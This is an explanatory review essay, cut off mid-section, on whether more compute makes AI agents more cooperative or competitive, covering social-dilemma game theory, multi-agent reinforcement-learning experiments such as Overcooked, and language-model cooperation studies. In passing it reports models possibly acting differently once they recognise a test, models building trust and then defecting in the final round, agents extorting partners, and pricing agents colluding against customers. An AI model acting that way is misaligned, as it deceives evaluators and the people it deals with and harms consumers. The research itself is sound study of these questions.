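# Whether Growing Compute Makes AI Agents More Cooperative or More Competitive with Humans

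## What compute buys and what counts as cooperating with people

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as negotiating a price, steering a car or placing an order. Most of today's agents run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers have improved these models largely by using more compute, the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Agents now do work that involves dealing with people and with agents working for other people, so researchers in machine learning, game theory and economics have begun to ask whether further growth in compute will make agents more cooperative or more competitive.

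The results so far conflict. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from two loose terms. "More compute" can refer to compute used in several different ways, and "cooperation" depends on whom one counts as a party to it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. They consider the problem fairly well defined for any given situation and set of agents, but that set might leave out people affected by the result.

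### What more compute pays for

Training compute is the computation used once, to produce a model. More of it allows a larger network, longer training on more data, or both. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown an estimated fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval, fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. More chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips all contributed.

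Developers also use compute for much besides training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In 2025 the company used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and about half to run finished models for users.

Test-time compute is the computation used each time someone runs a finished model. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers, uses more of it than a model that answers at once. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier agents with a range of budgets, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks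 by about 25 per cent. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. An agent can use its budget on one long attempt, exploring and repairing its mistakes, or on many shorter attempts in parallel, one of which may succeed.

On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual compute budget. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work and little where feedback is weak. Dealing with other parties often resembles the health questions more than the software tasks, because a bargaining agent rarely learns what the other side would have accepted. It would therefore be rash to assume that the software results apply to negotiation. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, found across more than 5,000 negotiation games that test-time compute did not reliably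 improve bargaining outcomes.

More compute also lets an agent use a longer memory. A language-model agent usually recalls earlier dealings by reading a record of them before each decision, so a longer record requires more computation every time. A developer with enough chips can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. There is no reason to expect these uses of compute to affect behaviour in the same way. A larger network may learn a manoeuvre that a smaller one could not. A longer memory lets an agent punish an old betrayal or repay an old favour. Running more copies changes the group in which each agent acts without changing the agent itself.

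### What experiments vary instead

Experiments on cooperation rarely measure compute because developers seldom disclose how much they used for a given model. Researchers instead vary something they can observe that probably correlates with compute.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) reported the oldest of these experiments in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained small neural networks by trial and error in two simulated games and suggested that the number of hidden units, the elements between a network's input and output, might be read as the agents' "cognitive capacity". Larger networks defected more in one game and less in the other. The number of hidden units measures only network size. Training a small network ten times longer uses more compute but leaves that number unchanged.

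Studies of language models often compare a developer's cheap models with its best ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 classic games. A firm's expensive models have generally used more compute than its cheap ones, but the firm may also have trained them differently. The models in this study also faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only against simple programmed strategies, while the other sixteen, mostly budget models, also played each other.

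Model generation is an even weaker stand-in for compute, because generations also differ in their data and training methods. Affonso found that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's, which is hard to explain by any single effect of compute. The OpenAI series also ends with GPT-5 Nano, one of the smallest models of its generation, so the newest model in that series may not have used more compute than earlier ones.

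A cleaner comparison keeps the same model and changes its reasoning setting. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and with none. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on "low", but each developer defines its own settings, so "low" may not mean the same amount of computation for both models. Switching reasoning off also may not remove its influence. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all modern models, including those that answer without reasoning first, on reasoning text produced by earlier models.

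Zhang and colleagues ranked more than 30 models by their leaderboard score on LMArena, a public site where people vote between pairs of answers. These scores reflect what voters like and are only loosely related to skill in strategy games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten models on six strategic games and found that strength in those games matched its own strategic ranking much more closely than it matched a general-capability leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) also reports that larger models were not reliably better at strategic play.

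### Being able to and tending to

Even a perfect measure of compute would not show what the compute changes in an agent. It could change the agent's capability, which is what it is able to do, its disposition, which is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, or both. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives the example of an agent that is quite able to deceive but has little tendency to do it.

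In Affonso's data, the 25 models differed little in skill but widely in how often they cooperated. Their scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 on games that test coordination and 0.11 on games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating goes against a player's immediate interest, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot versions of that game. Affonso argues that shared training text gives all the models similar skill, while each developer's later training sets how they use it. That is plausible, but the study only observed finished models and could not isolate the cause.

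An agent can also look cooperative because it lacks capability. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that current agents may "cooperate" in simple games because they are bad at pursuing the goal the experimenter gave them. Tewolde and colleagues' results include a good example. GPT-4o, the oldest model in their set, cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games, where the newer models nearly always defected. In some cases, its written reasoning shows that it recognised which action had the higher payoff and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Cooperation that results from random choice isn't evidence of goodwill, so its disappearance in later models doesn't show that they have less goodwill.

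Instructions also affect how models play. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total points, so a model that defected in a one-shot game was following instructions. In Affonso's sample prompt, the model is given the rules, the payoffs and the past moves and must make a choice, but it is given no goal, so its behaviour is closer to a default disposition. A model may still recognise either set-up as a test and act differently outside it, a problem that the Cooperative AI Foundation considers especially serious for games so unlike an agent's ordinary work.

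### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (take the self-serving action). The table below shows the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues used. Each cell gives the payoff to the player whose move is on the left.

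| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 3 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

In the prisoner's dilemma described here, a player scores 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but cooperating gives the other player 2 more points. If both players follow their own interest, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting in such games, both present in the prisoner's dilemma. Greed is a motive when defecting against a cooperator scores more than mutual cooperation (T > R), and fear is a motive when mutual defection scores more than cooperating with a defector (P > S).

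The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players starts with one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, which lies between 1 and n, and the players share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. Write cᵢ = 1 if player i contributes and cᵢ = 0 if not. Player i then receives

uᵢ = 1 − cᵢ + (α/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

*CoopEval* uses three players and α = 1.5, so each contributed unit returns 0.5 to every player, including the contributor. Contributing a unit therefore leaves the contributor 0.5 worse off but raises the group's total by 0.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, the third gets 2 and they get 1 each. Free-riding means taking a share of a common benefit without contributing to it, as the third player does here.

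### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Both games end in defection when players who care only about their own payoff play them once. Repetition can change that. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that both follow a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

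A player who keeps to the rule earns R in this round, R again with probability δ, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns T once, and P in every round that follows, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule pays at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

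With the payoffs above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting both have an expected total payoff of 4. At δ = 0.8, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments, the expected total is 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. The threat is credible because once the other player defects forever, returning to cooperation would earn 0 per round instead of 1.

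The same reasoning applies to the public goods game. With three players, the temptation is 2, the reward is 1.5 and the punishment is 1, so the threshold is again one half. The threshold rises with group size, to about 0.63 for ten players with the same α, because each player gets back less of their own contribution and so gains more by keeping it.

This result depends on several conditions. Players must be able to see a defection, must meet the same partners again, and must not know which round is the last. If they know, self-interested players defect in the last round because no one can punish them afterward. Expecting that, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Affonso told the models in the prompt that most games would last ten rounds, so the threshold does not apply to them. A high δ also does not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that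 unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing strategy alone.

The inequality doesn't include compute, but compute can still matter by making an agent better at working out the argument, remembering who defected, or defecting without detection. It can also change the payoffs. If a stronger agent could earn 1.5 per round after cooperation broke down, compared with 1 for a weaker agent, its threshold would be two thirds instead of one half.

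### Where people come in

The players in these games are usually AI systems on both sides. What their behaviour means for people depends on where the people stand.

Sometimes the two players are an AI and a person, and the AI raises the person's payoff by cooperating. For example, a self-driving car that wants to cross several lanes needs a human driver to make room, and the driver will do so more willingly if the car can be trusted to move on.

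An AI often acts for one person against others. Perplexity's shopping assistant, for instance, makes purchases for its users. If such an agent defects against a cooperative seller, its user gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 and the seller gets 0 instead of 2. The agent has helped one human and hurt another, so whether it is "cooperative with humans" depends on which human is meant. Dafoe and colleagues expected that machines would commonly act for particular people and affect others.

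In other cases, AIs deal with each other and the outcome affects people outside the game. Those people can be harmed when the agents fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars both refuse to give way and block the road for everyone behind them. They can also be harmed when the agents do cooperate. Suppose two shops let agents set their prices, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation earns the shops 4 between them instead of 2. The extra 2 comes from customers, who pay more for the same goods, and any customers who stop buying also lose out. If the agents expect to meet again with a probability of at least one half, the threat of a permanent price war can keep them from undercutting each other. Affonso cites experiments in which simple pricing programs learned to collude without being programmed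 to.

Benchmarks can score this kind of harm as success. In the traveler's dilemma, one of the four games in *CoopEval*, two sellers each pick a price level from 2 to 5. Careful self-interested reasoning drives both down to 2, but the outcome counts as most cooperative when both choose 5. The buyers have no payoff in the game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* tested models in a Cournot duopoly, where two firms decide how much to produce. It found that most of the Granite and Mistral models cooperated, while the Qwen3.5 and Llama models competed aggressively. Firms in this game cooperate by holding back output, which keeps prices up, so customers would be better off with the aggressive models.

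Dafoe and colleagues listed exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of their research programme, and Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about theirs. The warning also applies to contracts and mediators, which can secure cooperation where the threat of retaliation fails. Two agents could use them to fix prices as easily as to share a road.

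## Larger networks and longer training in simulated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, because a player only has to name one of two moves. In other settings an agent usually has to learn how to do either, and one can be much harder to learn than the other. Competing can be the harder one, since a pickpocket needs skills that an honest passer-by does not, but so can cooperating, as when two people carry a piano down a staircase. If a small neural network can learn only the easier behaviour, a larger one may learn the harder one as well, and will settle on it if it brings more reward. On this view, extra capacity favours cooperation in some settings and competition in others, depending on which is harder to learn and whether the harder one brings more reward.

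Leibo and colleagues proposed this idea to explain why network size had opposite effects in their two games. The explanation depends on the games' rules and on how the agents learned to play them.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the current situation s and estimates, for every action a open to the agent, the total reward that would follow. Writing Q(s, a) for that estimate, the agent corrects it by the rule

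Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The number η sets the size of each correction. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Most of the time a trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

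Two such agents learned at the same time in each game. Each maximised its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment, so neither reasoned about what the other was learning. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default.

In Gathering, agents move around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to keep the apples to oneself, and Leibo and colleagues counted frequent firing as defection. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if removed rivals stayed out for a long time. Where apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. These differences appeared early in training. When further training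 changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. Hunting alone counts as defection. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, others by finding the prey and waiting for their partner. Raising the bonus for a joint capture, or widening the distance within which it applied, made joint captures more common.

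Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other to estimate the four payoffs R, S, T and P. A larger network raised defection in Gathering and lowered it in Wolfpack, even though both games could produce a prisoner's dilemma and so could look the same in a payoff table.

Their explanation is that the larger network could learn the difficult behaviour in each game, which was attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Attacking requires tracking and aiming at a moving rival, whereas picking apples in peace hardly depends on what the other agent does. Wolves that hunt together have to coordinate, but a lone wolf can ignore its partner.

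This reading is sensible, but it rests on little evidence. Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, and they inferred how difficult each behaviour was from the rules instead of measuring it. A better test would be to make aiming easier, perhaps with a wider beam, and check whether the effect of network size in Gathering shrinks.

### Patience and experience

Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to the future, defected more in both games. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, an attack takes time now and brings extra apples only later. At their default discount factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 of an apple now. At 0.9 it would be worth about 0.005, so an attack would hardly ever seem worthwhile. Even patient agents didn't learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

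That seems to contradict the result for repeated games, where a high continuation probability makes cooperation easier to sustain. The likely reason is that grim trigger depends on memory. The agents in Gathering acted on what was currently in view and kept no record of earlier attacks, so a patient agent had a reason to invest in an attack and did not face lasting retaliation.

Leibo and colleagues also enlarged the store of recent experience from which each agent learned, from 100,000 to 1 million steps, which reduced defection in both games. They suggest that in Gathering, extra experience of a rival helps an agent with dodging more than with aiming. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chance to learn to hunt together. A larger network and a larger store both take more computing resources, but in Gathering they had opposite effects on defection.

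Researchers can now train agents in such games for far longer. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of nine games that run on graphics chips. Training in one of the simpler games completes a billion steps, 25 times as many as in Gathering, in less than three hours. Faster training did not solve the underlying dilemma. In Clean Up, agents earn points by picking apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. When each agent maximised its own reward, the average return was 0 because everyone was free-riding. The average rose to 970 when every agent received the group's total as its reward.

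The best result in Clean Up, 1,780, came when each agent valued another's reward half as much as its own. Guo and colleagues think that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and lets it free-ride on others' work. Selfish agents did much better in Coop Mining, where digging up gold takes more than one miner but rewards each of them well. They reached 446, compared with 741 for the best arrangement. Guo and colleagues varied the incentives but not the size of the networks, so their results don't test the idea about capacity, but they suggest that incentives can matter much more than the length of training.

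### When a more capable learner ends up worse off

A larger network can also hurt the party that uses it. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) studies learners that choose from a more or less expressive class of models. A more expressive class contains every model in the smaller class plus others, much as a large network can usually compute whatever a small one can. The extra options can make the learner's best result worse when other people respond to the learner, though they cannot if the rest of the world stays fixed.

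One of their examples involves people who object to a model's use of certain data. Here is a version with invented numbers. An app predicts whether its users will like a film. It is right 80 per cent of the time using their viewing history, and 90 per cent of the time if it also reads their private messages. If the app reads the messages, half of its users protest by rating films at random, and any prediction about a random rating is right half the time. The app's accuracy then falls to

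0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent.

An app that cannot read messages keeps its 80 per cent. It comes out ahead whenever more than a quarter of users would protest.

The more capable app might promise to ignore the messages, but the users have no reason to believe it, because as long as their ratings are honest, the app does better by breaking its promise. The limited app needs no promise because it can't use the messages. Both sides gain from the limit, since the users keep their privacy and the app gets honest ratings.

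Handina and Mazumdar prove a more general result for two-player games with a single equilibrium. Suppose the learner chooses θ, the other player chooses e, and f(θ, e) is the learner's loss, which it wants to keep small. Suppose also that the equilibrium (θ*, e*) is not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other pair of choices would make the learner better off without making the other player worse off. Then, under certain smoothness and convexity conditions, there is always some restriction on the learner's options that leads to a new equilibrium (θ′, e′) with

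f(θ′, e′) < f(θ*, e*).

The theorem requires the other player's best response to change when the learner's choice changes. This condition isn't met in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player who gives up the ability to defect gains nothing because the other player still does best by defecting.

They also simulated a 50-stage game in which the other player moved both players to richer stages only if the learner passed up the action with the highest immediate payoff. The learner's payoff generally rose, though irregularly, as they narrowed the range of strategies it could use.

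The theorem shows that a helpful restriction exists, but finding it may take knowledge of the other player's interests that the learner lacks. It does not imply that larger models usually do worse. More expressive models still help in a fixed environment and in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. They also help a learner that can commit to its behaviour before others respond, since it can commit to anything the smaller model would have done. So extra capability more reliably helps an agent in pure competition than one that needs other people's goodwill and cannot make a credible promise.

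### Good with copies, bad with people

People respond to what a machine does, but most of the agents in these experiments trained only with other agents. Many used self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that perform impressively against human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that success in contests hides a weakness, because a person's mistake can only help the machine in a contest but hurts both of them in a shared task. In their example, the machine picks a branch that scores 8 if the person also chooses well, but the person chooses badly and both get 1, the worst possible result.

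To test the argument, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, then plate and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so the game tests how well an agent can coordinate but does not measure its disposition when interests conflict.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that practised together. They trained a third kind with a model of human play, which they built from recorded games between people. In simulation, the agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with a stand-in for a human player. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model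 scored significantly higher overall than the other two (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two.

The self-play agents often failed in basic ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a self-play agent acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction around the ring, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. Carroll and colleagues noticed that these agents became more specialised as training went on, so more training of this kind may have made them worse partners. The gap between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. If so, part of the team's score came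 from the person adapting to the agent.

### Practising with worse partners

Recording human games is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start so that they would pick up different habits. They kept three versions of each agent, from the beginning, middle and end of its training, to represent cooks of different skill. Then they trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. The partners no longer learned during this stage, so only the new agent could adapt.

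The table shows the average number of soups the agent delivered per game with partners it had not met. It also shows the results when Strouse and colleagues left out the less skilled versions, with and without variation in the partners' network size and memory.

| Test partner | All versions | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
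| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

How the developer used compute mattered more here than the amount. Practice with earlier, less skilled versions of the training partners more than doubled the agent's score with the model of human play. Those versions were produced while training the final partners, so they required no extra partner training.

In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams that included the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001), and participants preferred it as a partner. One participant complained that some other agents "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The new agent also beat one trained on human data, but that comparison was not very demanding because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five human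 games per kitchen and used half of the data to train that agent's practice partner. A better model of human play might have narrowed the gap.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

These agents still trained in the same kitchens where they later met people. Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens would have to learn more general ways of working, perhaps closer to the ones people use. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training one agent through self-play, without a pool of partners, using a program that could generate about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agent worked better with unfamiliar agents, and achieved a higher cooperation score with people, than agents that had trained with varied partners in one kitchen. Self-play can therefore help prepare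 agents for human partners, although the earlier agents had been able to rely on habits that suited a single kitchen.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead selects both practice kitchens and practice partners during training. Their agent outperformed the other methods they tested in unfamiliar kitchens, and they evaluated it with both real people and models of human play.

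Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) give a less favorable explanation of this progress in *OvercookedV2*. They added situations to training that an agent might encounter with an unknown partner, and concluded from the results that most failures in *Overcooked* came from agents having seen too few situations rather than from a deeper difficulty in coordinating. If so, an agent that improves after meeting varied partners may be facing more familiar situations without having become better at working out what its partner wants. Gessler and colleagues consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. They built a new version in which partners sometimes have to agree on a way of working during the game, which they argue will require agents that adapt as they play.

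Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a pool of partners by self-play across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with that pool, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later, which partly requires anticipating the partner's next move. Removing this prediction task lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar agents.

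They first compared the methods in a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at the same goal. With new partners and new goal locations, an agent trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as the one trained on both kinds of variety. In *Overcooked*, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of its five competitors had. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

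Some evidence suggests that this agent adjusts to its partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues could tell from its internal activity, with better than chance accuracy, whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and their accuracy improved during a game. In one situation, the agent took its onion to the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a poorly trained partner it chose the pot that would get at least one soup finished. This partly answers Gessler and colleagues, though the human test still used the older game.

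The cause of the improvement is less clear. The pool of partners was about as varied as one produced by Strouse and colleagues' method, so greater variety probably doesn't explain the advantage over that method. The new method also uses more training compute than self-play on varied kitchens, because every partner in its pool was itself trained that way. Comparing the two at equal compute would show how much of the gain comes from the extra compute.

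### Varied opponents in a social dilemma

Cooks in *Overcooked* have no reason to defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether varied co-players would also help agents that care only about their own points. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per game and could use the record of the game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple program, and was not told whom it was facing. The program had one fixed probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each possible outcome of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew these probabilities at random.

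The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning methods. They ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner, and also when the researchers told them at the start of each game who the opponent was. Cooperation therefore required both varied opponents and a reason to work out the opponent's strategy during play.

Weis and colleagues used separate experiments to trace how agents come to cooperate. An agent that has met many kinds of opponent learns to adapt to each one within a game. This makes it open to extortion, in which the other player steers it into cooperating on unfair terms. When they froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share of the points. They then trained two such extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and over time both learned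 to cooperate.

The result may depend on the agents' limited abilities. All games lasted exactly 100 rounds, and self-interested players who know which round is last ought not to cooperate. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks behaved roughly as if the game had no end. A larger network that could keep track of the rounds might learn to defect near the end, which would be the harder behaviour to learn, as attacking was in Gathering. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary network size.

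The experiment also did not include people. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make larger AI models cooperative, since these also learn from varied material and adapt to recent input. But people adapt too, as the cooks did when they learned to step around a machine that did not give way. Someone who goes along with such an agent could end up like the frozen player, cooperating while the agent takes the larger share. The two extorting agents reached fairer terms only because each could put pressure on the other.

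## Cooperation in larger and newer language models

Language models are trained differently from the agents in Gathering or *Overcooked*. They first learn from large amounts of text, and developers then train them to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. Neither stage usually includes practice at the prisoner's dilemma, so a model's play reflects whatever it learned from the rest of its training. If more compute consistently made models more cooperative, or less, cooperation should rise or fall fairly steadily from small models to large ones, or from old models to new ones.

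### Newer models and larger models

The broadest comparison is Affonso's, with 51,906 trials of 38 games. Its cooperation rates range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Each rate is an average over ten games, of which only four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games and three are related group problems.

Cheap models changed sharply across generations. The figure for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini), while the figure for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (2.5) and 56.8 (3).

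Neither trend holds for the expensive models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, so the rate roughly doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. At Google, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7 per cent. A newer model may be more or less cooperative than the one it replaces, and a buyer could not have predicted which from these data.

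Cooperation shows more of a pattern when models are compared by size. The table lists models from four families, starting with the cheapest in each. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated just after its opponent had cooperated or defected. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 |
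| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |

In both OpenAI families and in Claude 4.5, the cheapest model cooperated least. Cooperation hardly differed between the two Gemini 3 models or between Sonnet and Opus. Where larger models cooperated more, it was mainly because they returned cooperation more reliably. They were not consistently more forgiving, so a person who defected once by mistake would gain little by dealing with the larger model. The full GPT-4.1 forgave a defection less often than its smaller versions did.

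The overall rates exaggerate the effect of size, because the cheap models, unlike the frontier ones, also played each other. Opus 4.5 was responding to a cooperative move 73 per cent of the time and Haiku only 50 per cent. If Haiku had kept its own response rates but faced Opus's mix of moves, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first, instead of 37, and about half of its gap with Opus would have disappeared. This correction is probably too large, because some of the programmed opponents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move). Those opponents cooperated with Opus partly because Opus had cooperated with them.

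### The last round

The models in Affonso's study could tell which round was the last, usually the tenth. They handled it in three main ways.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, in 55.6 per cent of ninth rounds and in 56.9 per cent of tenth rounds, so its cooperation did not fall in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. This is the late defection that Weis and colleagues' small networks did not learn. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate stayed below 3 per cent throughout.

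Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, while the Gemini models build up trust and then exploit it. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning fits that account, often referring to trust and reputation up to the ninth round and then to defection in the tenth. Affonso concedes that the Claude models may simply not apply backward reasoning to this kind of choice. The models also don't sort by developer as neatly as the three types imply. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1 per cent to 1.5 in the last round, much like Gemini, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9 to 32.2.

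GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini have similar average cooperation rates, but a customer would need a round-by-round record to know what to expect from the other side's agent at the end of a contract, when that agent has nothing more to gain from good relations.

### The developer or the size

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does, and suggests this is because each developer has its own post-training methods. The four frontier Claude models do look as if they were trained with the same methods, since their cooperation rates are within 2.5 points of each other.

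The evidence for the general claim is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose how many parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) these models have, so Affonso could not measure size directly. The table offered in support gives averages for each developer but does not compare how well developer and size predict cooperation.

In a rough calculation from the published rates, grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in their cooperation rates, but dividing them at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Splitting them into the nine frontier models and the other sixteen accounts for 36 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for a random split. On these numbers, price tier predicts cooperation about as well as developer does, though the tier also determined which opponents a model met. OpenAI's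 eight models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, so knowing that OpenAI built a model is little help in predicting its cooperation rate.

The study is also a single-author preprint with some inconsistent figures. It reports an average of 55.2 per cent for Anthropic, for example, but the six rates it lists for Anthropic's models average 60.2 per cent. The frontier models played each programmed opponent only once per game, so their rates are less certain than those of the cheap models.

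A better test of training's role is to hold model size fixed and change only the training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven families of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. For each family, it compared the model that had learned only from text with the same model after training on example answers and after training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games.

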